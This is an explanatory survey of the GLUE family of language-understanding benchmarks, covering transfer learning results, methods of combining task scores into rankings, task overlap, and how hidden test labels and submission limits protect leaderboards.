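OpenAI's GPT model scored 72.8 on GLUE in 2018, up from the previous best of 68.9, without training on more than one GLUE task at a time. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues first trained it to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books, which OpenAI says took a month on eight GPUs. They then fine-tuned it separately for each task, adding only an output layer and vectors for a few marker symbols, such as the one between two sentences.

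GPT did badly on the tasks meant to reward sharing knowledge. It got 56.0% on RTE, while a jointly trained recurrent network got 61.7%. On WNLI it got 53.4%, which is worse than always giving the most common answer. Its lead came from larger tasks such as MNLI, where it got 82.1% and the best jointly trained baseline got 74.1%. Radford and colleagues thought joint training would probably help on RTE too, but they had not tried it.

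In *BERT*, published a few months later, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a model on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia to fill in missing words using the words on both sides, whereas GPT uses only the words to the left. They also fine-tuned a separate copy for each task. For a task with two possible labels, the larger version of BERT needs only 2,048 new weights in addition to its roughly 340 million pretrained ones. They reported a GLUE score of 80.5 (the SuperGLUE paper gives 80.2) and 70.1% on RTE. Going from the 110-million-parameter version to the larger one helped most on tasks with little training data, adding 8.4 points on CoLA and 3.7 on RTE, but only 2.1 on MNLI and 0.9 on QQP.

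Copies of a pretrained model that are fine-tuned on separate tasks share only a starting point. Fine-tuning then changes all of their parameters, and nothing one copy learns from its task reaches the others. This still meets GLUE's aim as the 2018 paper worded it, because only separate models without pretraining were meant to become uncompetitive, and they did. But the copies share knowledge more loosely than tasks trained jointly in one network, and the average score does not distinguish the two approaches.

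### Combining the two

Labelled tasks could still help each other after pretraining. In *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, Liu, He and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on all nine GLUE tasks at once, with a separate output layer for each, then fine-tuned it on individual tasks. The resulting model, MT-DNN, raised the GLUE score from 80.5 to 82.7. RTE accuracy rose from 70.1% to 81.4%, which accounts for more than half of the gain in the average, while MNLI accuracy hardly changed. As a control, they trained the same architecture on one task at a time. This version scored 72.0% on RTE's development data and the jointly trained version scored 83.4%, so the gain came from the other tasks and not from the new output layers.

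A simpler method is to train on a large labelled dataset and then on the small labelled dataset for the target task. This raised GPT's score on RTE from 56.0% to 69.1%. In the 2020 talk *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*, Bowman said that several of the strongest models on GLUE and SuperGLUE used some form of this method.

Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) got the top GLUE score with RoBERTa, mainly through better pretraining. They kept BERT's architecture but trained it for longer, and on 160 GB of text instead of about 16 GB. Their entry scored 88.5 in July 2019 without joint training, which most of the other top entries used, though for RTE, STS-B and MRPC they started from a model already trained on MNLI. A single RoBERTa model without that MNLI training got 86.6% on RTE's development data, compared with BERT's 70.4%. Although that set has fewer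 than 300 examples, a gap of 16 points is too large to be chance. Pretraining on raw text alone could probably have produced most of the progress on RTE after BERT.

The scores in this table are from GLUE's test data.

| System | What it learns from raw text | Help from other labelled tasks | GLUE score | RTE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks, separate | Word representations | None | 66.5 | 50.4% |
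| Recurrent network, joint | Word representations | All nine tasks together | 70.0 | 58.9% |
| GPT | Whole model | None | 72.8 | 56.0% |
| GPT, trained in sequence | Whole model | A larger dataset first | 76.9 | 69.1% |
| BERT, larger version | Whole model | None | 80.5 | 70.1% |
| MT-DNN | Whole model | All nine tasks together | 82.7 | 81.4% |
| RoBERTa, several models combined | Whole model | MNLI first, for three tasks | 88.5 | 88.2% |

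### SuperGLUE's rule and decaNLP's

Under SuperGLUE's rules, entrants need not use "any form of parameter sharing or shared initialization". Wang and colleagues' own baseline, which scored 69.0, fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each of the eight tasks. The copies had a common starting point, but the rules make even that optional. Wang and colleagues left joint training to future work. A second version of the baseline, first trained on a large related dataset for four of the tasks, scored 71.5. On RTE, the extra step raised accuracy from 71.6% to 79.0%.

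SuperGLUE made training data scarcer. Seven of its eight tasks have fewer than 10,000 training examples, and three have fewer than 600. It drops MNLI and QQP, so a team that wants a large labelled dataset for inference or paraphrase has to use one from outside the benchmark, which the rules allow. This brings SuperGLUE closer than GLUE to Bowman's goal of a model that needs very few examples. However, better models did not always score higher when data was scarce. On the pronoun task, which has 554 training examples, BERT scored 64.3%, slightly below the 65.1% from always choosing the most common answer.

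Every system in the table above would break decaNLP's ban on task-specific parameters, because each has at least a separate output layer for each task. The ban ensures that one system handles every task, but in 2018 it lowered accuracy on several of them. McCann and colleagues recovered some of the loss by training their joint network on question answering alone before adding the other nine tasks, which raised its total from 562.7 to 571.7.

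GLUE let teams share parameters across tasks only where it helped. Wang and colleagues later wrote that the lack of restrictions seemed to have suited the research that followed. Because of this freedom, however, a high GLUE score is weaker evidence of a single general system than a high decaNLP score would be.

### Comparing pretrained models in other languages

By the time teams built suites for other languages, pretraining was the normal way to do well on them, and some teams released training text with their benchmarks. Xu and colleagues released CLUE with 214 GB of raw Chinese text, about 76 billion words, while Chinese Wikipedia has about 1.1 GB. Chinese models had trained on different and fairly small collections, so it was hard to tell whether one did better because of its architecture or its text. A common corpus would let researchers compare architectures fairly.

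Xu and colleagues fine-tuned nine pretrained models on each CLUE task, adding a new output layer each time. The models' average scores ranged from 56.0 for a very small model to 74.9 for a large Chinese RoBERTa. Only three of the nine had been pretrained on the CLUE corpus, so the results do not separate the effect of architecture from the effect of pretraining text.

GLUE's original incentive still had an effect in CLUE. The runner-up, ALBERT-xxlarge, averaged 72.5, and nearly all of the winner's lead came from the smallest task, a set of pronoun puzzles with 1,244 training examples. The winner got 81.4% on it and the runner-up 61.5%. Without that task, the two models would be about 0.2 points apart. The task did reward whatever the winner had learned in pretraining, but the ranking of the top two models depended on its 290 test questions.

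KLUE's builders also released their own pretrained Korean models, KLUE-BERT and KLUE-RoBERTa. Suites like these can show which pretrained model is the better starting point for work in a language. But fine-tuning a model separately on each task does not test whether it can use what it learns from one labelled task on another.

### One model for every task

Some researchers did go back to a single model. Google's T5 reads and writes text for every task, so it answers an inference question by writing a word such as "entailment". This format is close to decaNLP's, but T5 had far more pretraining. According to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the version with 11 billion parameters scored 88.9 on SuperGLUE, compared with a previous best of 84.6, and a version with 3 billion parameters scored 86.4.

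*HyperPrompt* (2022) used GLUE and SuperGLUE for something close to the original purpose. To measure transfer among tasks, it trained T5 models on many of them together, with learned prompts that tell the shared model which task it is doing. It scored each task with the training snapshot that did best on that task. That is reasonable for studying transfer, but the reported average may not be the score of any single model.

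OpenAI tested GPT-3 (2020) on SuperGLUE without training it on the tasks, instead putting 32 solved examples from a task in the prompt before the question. It averaged 71.8, a little above a fine-tuned BERT and far below T5. FewGLUE, a version of SuperGLUE with 32 training examples per task, was released the same year, and its makers used it to show that much smaller models could match GPT-3. FewCLUE followed in 2021 with nine Chinese tasks. These few-shot suites, which give a system only a few labelled examples, come closest to testing what GLUE's designers wanted, because no one can train a useful model from scratch on 32 examples. Bowman thought such tests would probably encourage good representations, but warned that they might not match the setting researchers care about, since people who need a system for a task can often collect more examples.

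### Who fine-tunes on GLUE now

Researchers still fine-tune on GLUE, mostly to compare methods or starting points. Developers of new encoders (models that, like BERT, read text but don't generate it) use it to show that their pretraining is better than earlier attempts. ModernBERT (December 2024) and NeoBERT (2025) were both released with GLUE results. NorBERTo's developers ran Portuguese tests in 2026 for the same purpose.

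The other main use is in research on parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adapts a large model to a task by training only a tiny part of it. Belanec, Pecher and colleagues (2025) note in *PEFT-Bench* that researchers test many new methods primarily on GLUE and SuperGLUE, and often on older models such as RoBERTa and T5. Their benchmark compares seven methods on 27 datasets, including eight GLUE tasks and seven SuperGLUE tasks, using a Llama 3 model with about 8 billion parameters. One method, BitFit, trains 163,840 parameters per task, or about 0.002% of the model. LoRA, the most widely used, trains 14.7 million, or about 0.2%.

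According to the 2018 GLUE paper, a good system should share trained parameters across tasks while keeping some task-specific components. The methods in PEFT-Bench fit that description more closely than separate copies of BERT do, because almost all of the model stays the same from task to task. But the purpose is to save memory, since a small add-on takes much less to train and store than a full copy. As with the BERT copies, no knowledge passes between tasks, because each add-on is trained on one dataset.

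LoRA raised the model's F1 score on MNLI from 59.2 to 91.1, and on QQP from 0.5 to 88.2. The model probably almost never gave the label "duplicate" on QQP until training taught it when to use it, since a score of 0.5 out of 100 is too low to measure how well it understands questions. Belanec and colleagues concluded that these methods teach a model the structure of a task but can damage its reasoning. On a set of school maths problems, the score fell from 79.2 to 69.1 after LoRA training on problems of the same kind.

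Belanec and colleagues also trained each method five times from different random starting points, mostly on small datasets, to measure how much its results varied. LoRA's results varied more than those of most other methods on CB and the pronoun task, two of the smallest tasks. The team added maths and programming tasks to the benchmark, partly because developers often train large language models on GLUE and SuperGLUE data. A model that has already seen RTE's examples may score well on it without using knowledge from other tasks.

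## The single score

GLUE ranks systems by one number, and computing it takes two steps. If a task has more than one metric, the website averages them to get a task score out of 100. It then takes the plain mean of the task scores:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tasks and each s is the score on one task. SuperGLUE uses the same rule. On its inference task CB, BERT got an accuracy of 83.6 and an F1 of 75.7, which average to about 79.7. F1 combines the share of a system's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds. On MultiRC, where systems mark candidate answers as true or false, BERT got an F1 of 70.0 and marked every candidate correctly for 24.0% of the questions, which average to a task score of 47.0. Averaging these two task scores with those of the other six tasks gives BERT an overall score of 69.0.

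"Lacking a fair criterion with which to weight the contributions of each task", Wang and colleagues took the simplest option and counted every task equally. Equal weights still have consequences that nobody argued for. Four of GLUE's nine tasks are inference tasks, so inference makes up 44% of the score, while grammar, which only CoLA tests, makes up 11%.

### Adding unlike units

GLUE's tasks use different metrics, so a point on one task is not equivalent to a point on another. *IGU-LoRA* (2026), a paper about a fine-tuning method, lists the official metrics. SST-2, QNLI and RTE use accuracy, and MNLI uses the mean of its accuracies on two test sets. MRPC and QQP average accuracy with F1. STS-B uses the mean of two correlations between the system's similarity ratings and people's. CoLA uses the Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A system that only guesses gets about 0 on CoLA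 and about 50 on RTE.

This means the average has no natural zero. On SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues found that a program that always gives the most common answer, without using the text, scored 47.1. A bag-of-words model, which averages the vectors of the words in a text and ignores their order, scored only 44.3.

Much of the difference comes from MultiRC. The program that guesses the most common answer got an F1 of 61.1 there, so it must have marked candidates as true, because a system that never does gets an F1 of zero. The bag-of-words model got 0.0, so it must have marked almost none as true. Neither had learned to answer the questions, but their task scores differ by about 30 points, which makes a difference of nearly 4 points in the overall average.

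People scored an estimated 89.8 on SuperGLUE, and BERT scored 69.0, about three quarters of the human score. If 47.1 is the starting point, BERT closed only about half the gap to the human score.

### One task's weight in CLUE

CLUE also weights its tasks equally. To show the effect, the table uses baseline results from Xu and colleagues to break down the lead of RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large (74.90) over ALBERT-xxlarge (72.49) by task. The last column is the difference on each task divided by nine, which is what the task adds to RoBERTa's lead.

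| Task | Test items | RoBERTa | ALBERT | Difference | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News titles | 10,000 | 58.61 | 59.46 | −0.85 | −0.09 |
| App descriptions | 2,600 | 62.98 | 62.89 | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| Pronoun puzzles (Winograd) | 290 | 81.38 | 61.54 | +19.84 | +2.20 |
| Customer questions | 3,900 | 76.55 | 75.60 | +0.95 | +0.11 |
| Paper keywords | 3,000 | 82.13 | 83.63 | −1.50 | −0.17 |
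| Inference | 3,000 | 78.20 | 77.70 | +0.50 | +0.06 |
| Answers in Wikipedia passages | 4,900 | 76.58 | 75.15 | +1.43 | +0.16 |
| Idioms | 23,000 | 85.37 | 83.15 | +2.22 | +0.25 |
| Multiple-choice reading | 3,900 | 72.32 | 73.28 | −0.96 | −0.11 |

The pronoun puzzles account for 2.2 of the 2.4 points, and ALBERT is ahead on three of the other eight tasks. One pronoun question affects the average as much as 79 idiom questions do.

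The gap on the puzzles is too large to be chance, even with 290 questions, and GLUE's designers wanted small tasks to count, so the ranking isn't wrong. But a reader who sees 74.90 and 72.49 will probably think the first model is a little better at most tasks, when it is much better at the puzzles and about equal on the others.

The pronoun puzzles also reverse the order of two models lower in CLUE's ranking. RoBERTa-wwm-ext-base scored 71.17 overall and RoBERTa-large scored 71.01, although RoBERTa-large did better on six of the nine tasks. RoBERTa-large got 62.44 on the puzzles and the smaller model got 72.07. Without the puzzles, RoBERTa-large would lead by about a point.

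Tasks on which systems can still gain many points can change this kind of average the most. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), the most efficient way to climb a ranking by training specifically for its tests is to start with the task that offers the largest possible gain and continue until the total gain equals the gap in the averages times the number of tasks. ALBERT would need 9 × 2.41, or about 21.7 points. It could get them all from the pronoun puzzles, where people score 98, by going from 61.5 to just over 83, but not from the app descriptions, where people score only 66.

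### KLUE and the suites that do average

Park and colleagues give no overall score for KLUE, their Korean suite. They write that "simple averaging of scores of different scales and interpretations could be highly misleading", and they discuss each task separately. The table gives one metric per task for the three strongest of the similarly sized models they call "base" models.

| Task | Metric | KLUE-BERT | KoELECTRA | KLUE-RoBERTa |
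|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classification | F1 | **85.73** | 84.59 | 85.07 |
| Sentence similarity | Correlation | 90.85 | 92.46 | **92.50** |
| Inference | Accuracy | 81.63 | **85.63** | 84.83 |
| Named entities | F1, whole names | 83.97 | **86.11** | 84.60 |
| Relation extraction | F1 | 66.44 | 62.85 | **67.65** |
| Dependency parsing | Correct labelled links | 88.05 | 87.77 | **88.32** |
| Reading comprehension | Exact match | 62.32 | 59.82 | **68.67** |
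| Dialogue state tracking | All slots right | 46.64 | 41.58 | **47.49** |

Each of the three models wins something. (In their text, Park and colleagues credit KoELECTRA with sentence similarity and KLUE-BERT with dialogue, but their figures put KLUE-RoBERTa just ahead on both.)

KLUE's results also support the worry about scales. Across the nine models of various sizes that Park and colleagues tested, scores for labelled links in dependency parsing range only from 86.7 to 88.7, while exact match in reading comprehension ranges from 27.5 to 75.6. In a plain average, reading comprehension would therefore have a large effect on the ranking and parsing almost none. Scores also depend on the metric. On dialogue, KLUE-RoBERTa filled in every slot correctly only 47.5% of the time, but its F1 on individual slots was 91.6.

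Applying GLUE's rule to KLUE's figures anyway gives KLUE-RoBERTa 80.8, KLUE-BERT 79.0 and KoELECTRA 78.5. KoELECTRA would come last, even though it is the best of the three at inference and at finding names, so someone who wanted a model for either task would do better to read the table.

Most suites in the family average their task scores. CLUE takes the plain mean of nine tasks. *NumGLUE* (2022), a set of arithmetic problems, takes the unweighted mean of F1 over eight tasks that range from about 400 examples to nearly 50,000. XGLUE, the multilingual suite, averages each task over its languages and then averages the tasks, as Shavrina and Malykh (2021) explain in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*. Their table ranks XGLUE's understanding tasks separately from its text-writing tasks. KILT, a suite for knowledge-heavy tasks, gives only task scores, as KLUE does. decaNLP's total ranks systems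 in the same order as an average would if every system attempts every task.

### Geometric and harmonic means

Shavrina and Malykh proposed keeping a single score but replacing the arithmetic mean with the geometric or harmonic mean. The geometric mean multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. The harmonic mean divides n by the sum of the reciprocals, 1/x₁ + … + 1/xₙ. Both give a system with one very weak task a lower score than the arithmetic mean does. Suppose one system scores 90 and 50 on two tasks and another scores 70 and 69. The first has the higher arithmetic mean, 70 to 69.5, but the second has the higher geometric mean, 69.5 to 67.1, and the higher harmonic mean, 69.5 to 64.3.

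Shavrina and Malykh re-ranked the systems on GLUE and SuperGLUE in May 2021, when the leading systems scored above the human baseline on both. When they averaged the task scores with the geometric or harmonic mean instead of the arithmetic mean, people came first. They concluded that machines had not yet reached the human level on SuperGLUE.

In Shavrina and Malykh's SuperGLUE calculation, people rank first because of the choice of tests, not the type of mean. The calculation covers the eight scored tasks and two diagnostic sets that SuperGLUE leaves out of its score. People did much better than the machines on the larger diagnostic set. Over all ten results, even the plain mean puts people ahead of the best system, DeBERTa, by 89.4 to 88.3. Over the eight scored tasks alone, the geometric mean puts DeBERTa ahead, by 89.9 to 89.1. The choice of tests probably had the same effect on GLUE,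 which Shavrina and Malykh count as 11 tasks. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, also tried the geometric mean on GLUE, and the top seven systems were the same as under the plain mean.

The argument for these means comes from measuring computer speed. If a machine does several jobs of equal size at different speeds, the harmonic mean of those speeds is its true overall speed. But if several tests have the same number of questions, the plain mean of the accuracies is exactly the percentage of all the questions that the system got right. Neither alternative mean works with zero or negative scores, which some metrics, such as the Matthews correlation, can produce.

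### Ranks and votes

Rofin and colleagues ranked the systems on each task and combined the rankings instead of the scores. They treated each task as a voter and each system as a candidate, and took their rules for combining the rankings from social choice theory, the study of how groups reach decisions. This avoids adding accuracy to correlation, because ranks are on the same scale for every task.

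Different rules can pick different winners from the same results. Suppose systems A, B and C are tested on nine tasks. From best to worst, they rank A, B, C on four tasks, B, C, A on three, and C, B, A on two. A wins the most tasks, but B has the best average rank.

- The plurality rule counts first places. A wins with four, against three for B and two for C.
- The Borda rule gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. B wins with 12, against 8 for A and 7 for C.
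- The Dowdall rule gives 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second and 1/3 for a third. B wins with 6.0, against 5.7 for A and 4.8 for C.
- The Condorcet rule looks for a system that beats each of the others on more tasks than it loses. B beats A by five tasks to four and C by seven to two, so B wins.

A is the best system for someone who needs the top result on the most tasks, and B is best for someone who wants to avoid bad results. Rofin and colleagues suggest choosing a rule based on what the user needs.

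On a GLUE leaderboard with 30 entries, the human baseline rose from 15th place to second under the plurality and Dowdall rules, because people had the best score on several tasks, such as RTE. On SuperGLUE, the human baseline ranked first under both rules. The Borda rule changed the rankings much less, and on GLUE it put the same seven systems at the top as the plain mean did.

Rofin and colleagues also examined the task weights, which Wang and colleagues had been unable to settle. They found that 10 of the 22 systems on SuperGLUE could win by the Condorcet rule under some choice of weights. T5, for example, wins if BoolQ and MultiRC each get half the weight and the other tasks get none. RoBERTa does not win under any weights. This analysis distinguishes systems that are the best choice for some purpose from systems that are never the best, which a single average can't do.

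Voting rules have faults too. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) uses accuracy, time taken and answer length as the voters on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so majority voting gives no winner. The paper reports the same kind of circular result in 51 of the 57 subjects.

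Gordienko and colleagues' other example ranks 15 models on world history by their average place on the three metrics. Claude-3-Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. The researchers then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so only Claude-3-Opus lost a place on speed. Claude-3-Opus fell to fifth, below GPT-3.5, though neither model had changed. The same kind of reversal occurred in 44 subjects.

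The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of votes. Gordienko and colleagues point out that real metrics do not produce every possible set of rankings. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they checked, the rankings in all 57 subjects had a structure that rules out cycles. Some evaluations already use rank-based rules. MTEB, a benchmark for text vectors, uses Borda scores, and the evaluation suite HELM uses the mean win rate, which gives the same order as Borda scores.

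The plain mean avoids this problem because a new entry cannot change another system's average. Rofin and colleagues tested this on GLUE by picking two systems, adding the others one at a time and counting how often the order of the two reversed. The mean produced no reversals, the Borda rule about eight, and the Copeland rule, which compares systems in pairs, about three. Some rules also produce many ties. Under plurality, 25 of the 30 systems shared a score with another, because most never came first on any task.

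### Weighing the questions

Another option is to give up task scores and work from the individual questions. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's properties together. In a common version, the probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half.

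Suppose a test has four questions, two with a discrimination of 2 and two with a discrimination of 0.5. System A gets the first two right and system B the other two, so both score 50%. In this model the estimate of ability depends on the total discrimination of the questions answered correctly, which is 4 for A and 1 for B, so A gets the higher estimate. Questions that weak systems answer correctly about as often as strong ones, perhaps because the label is wrong, hardly count.

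*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) uses modelling of this general kind to derive an overall score for MMLU from question-by-question results. It does so because MMLU's subjects have very different numbers of questions, and the questions behave differently from one subject to another. Both reasons would apply to GLUE too. Models that do well in one subject tend to do well in others, so results in one can improve the estimate for another. But the method needs every system's answer to every question, which GLUE's public leaderboard doesn't include. The score is also harder to explain to an outsider than an average.

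### Counting the cost

None of these methods accounts for the resources a system needs to run unless someone adds them as a metric. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, argued that leaderboards ignore the resources needed to make a prediction. In their example, a simple word-counting model gets 78% on a task, an older neural network 81% and a BERT-based system 92%. Many people might want a small, fast model that gets 85%, but it would not top the leaderboard.

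They did not propose a formula, because users differ too much. They wanted leaderboards to require each entry to report its size, energy use and speed, and to let users set their own weights. To find those weights, they suggested asking people what they would pay for an improvement, such as cutting the response time from 200 to 100 milliseconds. A user might, for instance, give up one point of accuracy to save 100 milliseconds. That user would prefer a system with 88% accuracy that takes 50 milliseconds (88 − 0.5 = 87.5) to one with 92% accuracy that takes 500 milliseconds (92 − 5 = 87).

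Dynascore, a method from 2021, uses an exchange rate of this kind. Rofin and colleagues tried something similar with votes. They fine-tuned seven small models on GLUE and weighted performance at 0.4 and efficiency and fairness at 0.3 each. DeBERTa and RoBERTa, first and second by average GLUE score, dropped out of the top three, and DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, came first. Dynascore had left the performance ranking unchanged, which Rofin and colleagues attributed to its weight of 0.5 on performance. The result depends heavily on the weights, which is a good argument for letting users choose them.

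### Which tasks, and how many

Every method of combining scores starts from a list of tasks, and a different list can produce a different winner. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) re-ranked about 55 models using only some of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different top-three rankings.

Many of the 55 models were variants of one architecture with a different activation function or normalization scheme, so small differences could easily reorder them. Scores on half a benchmark are also noisier than scores on the whole. But leaderboards also fill up with similar models, and first place gets most of the attention.

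Dehghani and colleagues object to the mean partly because one bad score can ruin the average of a system that excels at another task. Rofin and colleagues have the opposite doubt, questioning whether a good result on one task should make up for a bad one on another. A geometric mean would help only with the second concern, since addressing the first would require penalizing weak results less, not more.

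Other researchers have found that the tasks overlap a great deal. *Vygotsky Distance* (Surkov and Yamshchikov, 2024) measures how alike two tasks are by counting the pairs of models that they rank in opposite orders. If one task ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B, the rankings differ on one of the three pairs. Surkov and Yamshchikov named the measure after the psychologist Lev Vygotsky because it depends on the learners and not on the content of the tasks.

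They used published results for 193 models on GLUE, 34 on SuperGLUE, 23 on RussianSuperGLUE and 12 on CLUE. On GLUE, most of the inference tasks were close together. RTE was an exception, although it has the same format. They then split each suite in two and trained simple classifiers to predict, from two models' scores on the first part, which model would have the higher average on the second. The predictions were right nearly 80% of the time with at most 40% of the tasks in the first part.

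That result is less impressive than it sounds, since guessing would be right about half the time and many pairs are easy, such as a small old model against a large new one. Surkov and Yamshchikov also picked the best split for each suite after trying the alternatives, which makes the result look better than if they had chosen the split in advance. For CLUE they had only 12 models. Their abstract says that most suites could be at least 40% smaller, but the experiment fits the different claim in their conclusion, that 40% of a suite is enough.

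More recent work on larger collections supports this. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) analysed 60 models on 44 tasks and found that a few factors accounted for most of the pattern in the scores. *BenchScope* (2026) examines six benchmarks that a public leaderboard had run on 4,576 models and estimates that together they provide about 1.7 independent signals. Removing MMLU-Pro changed that estimate by less than 0.02. IFEval, which tests instruction following, had the weakest links to the others and added the most information.

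These findings are probably compatible with the six winners on SuperGLUE. The same models can be generally strong across tasks while the order of the top few, where the differences are small, changes from task to task. A short list of tasks may therefore be enough to separate good models from bad ones but not to identify the best one.

When scores on different tasks mostly rise and fall together, the exact weights in an average hardly matter, but the average counts much the same ability several times and gives little weight to a task that measures something different. Dropping the overlapping tasks is also risky. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) presents a method for predicting missing scores from known ones, but warns that a benchmark is not unnecessary just because its score is currently predictable. Models trained hard on one skill could break the pattern, and nobody would notice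 if the test for that skill had been dropped.

### The case for one number

Even critics of leaderboards credit them with much progress. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky write that benchmarks such as GLUE helped drive advances by rewarding more accurate models. Dehghani and colleagues say much the same about shared benchmarks in general. Xu and colleagues describe benchmarks with a single metric across many tasks as a key driving force behind the rapid improvement of language models. These judgments come from people who worked in the field at the time, and they are hard to test because pretraining and much larger computers arrived in the same years. Still, a shared target plausibly helped many separate groups work on the same problem.

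Anyone can also check a plain mean with a calculator. It shows how far apart two systems are as well as which is ahead, and an old score stays the same when new systems arrive. SuperGLUE's designers wanted a simple measure of progress. The mean tracks the field from year to year better than a Borda score, which depends on which other systems have entered, though it may not measure understanding.

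Omitting an overall score also has a drawback. KLUE reports 14 figures for each model, so many teams can say that they lead on something. Park and colleagues could name a strongest model without an average because their largest model was best on most of the tasks. If the results had been closer, readers would probably have calculated their own average.

GLUE's leaderboard shows each system's task scores next to their mean, which allowed Rofin and colleagues and Shavrina and Malykh to re-rank the systems. Anyone who needs a system for one purpose can look only at the scores for the relevant task.

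## Hidden test labels and leaderboards

GLUE's website publishes each system's score on every task but not the test answers, so a team must submit its system's predictions to get an official score.

A team downloads unlabelled test sentences, labelled training sets, and smaller labelled development sets for checking and tuning its system before the test. After the team uploads its predictions, a grading script on Google's cloud service compares them with the hidden answers, and the GLUE website ranks the system by its average score. Wang and colleagues took this procedure from SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, and Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests.

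The makers of CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI gave the GLUE team unpublished test labels. Labels for the other five tasks were already public in some form, because GLUE reused older datasets. GLUE's download leaves them out, but a determined team could find the original files and match up the sentences. Wang and colleagues describe their leaderboard as "based primarily on privately-held test data". About 97% of the test items do belong to the four private tasks, mainly because QQP has 391,000 of them. But the overall score is an average across the nine tasks, and five of those depend on entrants not looking up the answers.

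Each score also reveals a little about the hidden labels. Suppose a team changes one of its 146 WNLI answers and submits again. If its accuracy rises by 0.7 points, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. By repeating this for each answer, the team could work out the whole answer key in 147 submissions. Few teams would do this on purpose, but something similar happens by accident when a team submits many versions of a system and keeps the one with the best test score. GLUE therefore limits each user to two submissions a day, so 147 submissions would take 74 days.

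### SuperGLUE's rules

SuperGLUE keeps the daily limit and adds a monthly limit of six submissions. Its pronoun task also has 146 test items, so the same trick would take one user just over two years. SuperGLUE also restricts how teams can use the data.

Teams may train on almost any public or private data, but they must use SuperGLUE's own versions of the task datasets. Other public versions divide the examples differently, so their training sets could include items from SuperGLUE's test set. For WiC, a task on word senses, teams also may not use the sense-marked example sentences from WordNet, VerbNet and Wiktionary that the labels came from, because a system could look up the answers in them.

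The rules also forbid any use of the unlabelled test data in development. A team could otherwise continue a model's pretraining on the test passages and so adapt it to those texts.

Systems also may not share information between test examples. In GLUE's WNLI, for example, one sentence about Joan and Susan produces two test items, one with each name in place of the pronoun, and normally only one is right. A system that compares the two can choose the likelier one without being able to judge either alone. Wang and colleagues had already replaced an early release of QNLI because systems could solve it as an easier task than the intended one.

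The last requirement is that a paper name and cite the datasets it uses, including those in the benchmark, before its system can appear on the SuperGLUE leaderboard. Otherwise researchers might cite only SuperGLUE, and the people who collected the data would get no credit.

The website can count submissions, but most of the other rules depend on trust, because a file of predictions does not show what a model was trained on, or even that a model produced it. For example, a person could fill in all 146 pronoun answers by hand.

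### Leaderboards in other languages and fields

CLUE, the Chinese suite, has a partial remedy. Its leaderboard scores uploaded predictions as GLUE's does, but Xu and colleagues mark a result as "certified" if the model is open source and they can reproduce the score. Reproducing the score would expose answers written by hand, but not a model trained on the test data, because that model would get the same high score again. Models available only through a company's paid service cannot be certified.

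Some other suites ask for predictions too, though the arrangements vary a good deal.

| Suite | Language or field | How a team gets a test score |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE | English | Uploads predictions, at most two submissions a day |
| SuperGLUE | English | Uploads predictions, at most two submissions a day and six a month |
| CLUE | Chinese | Uploads predictions; the organisers certify results they can reproduce |
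| RussianSuperGLUE | Russian | Submits a zipped set of prediction files |
| bgGLUE | Bulgarian | Uploads predictions for nine tasks, at most two submissions a day |
| CLUB | Catalan | Sends prediction files through a web form |
| BLURB | Biomedical English | Emails zipped predictions to the organisers |
| skLEP | Slovak | Scores its own predictions against public labels |
| ltzGLUE | Luxembourgish | Runs its own evaluation on the released data |

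bgGLUE is the closest to GLUE, with the same daily limit and a sample submission for teams to copy. For Russian, DeepPavlov's *Russian SuperGLUE Submission*, part of the documentation for an open-source language toolkit, describes a command that runs a ready-made model on one task and saves the answers under the file name the leaderboard requires. CLUB's *Instructions for submitting* lists eight prediction files. For BLURB, Microsoft accepts predictions on any or all of the datasets, so a team can enter without covering the whole suite.

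The downloads for KLUE and JGLUE, the Korean and Japanese suites, include labelled training and development sets but not labelled test sets. Researchers who use only the downloads therefore report development scores.

Šuppa and colleagues published skLEP's test labels. Most of the Slovak datasets were already public, so hiding the labels would have protected little. With public labels, a team can score its own system without waiting for the organisers, and the leaderboard links each result to the model's settings and the evaluation script. This makes results easier to check than GLUE's, where an outsider sees only a score. Šuppa and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the labels departs from GLUE and that the test sets could end up in future models' training data.

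### Which servers still work

It is hard to establish which of these servers still grade submissions in December 2026, because instructions often stay online after a service stops. *nyu-mll/glue-baselines issues and pull requests*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the problems users have reported with GLUE's code and website, includes a report that the leaderboard was down and, from well over a year later, one from another user who could not log in. Someone closed the login report after four comments, which suggests that the site was running again. The outage report remained open, but developers often leave reports open after fixing the problem.

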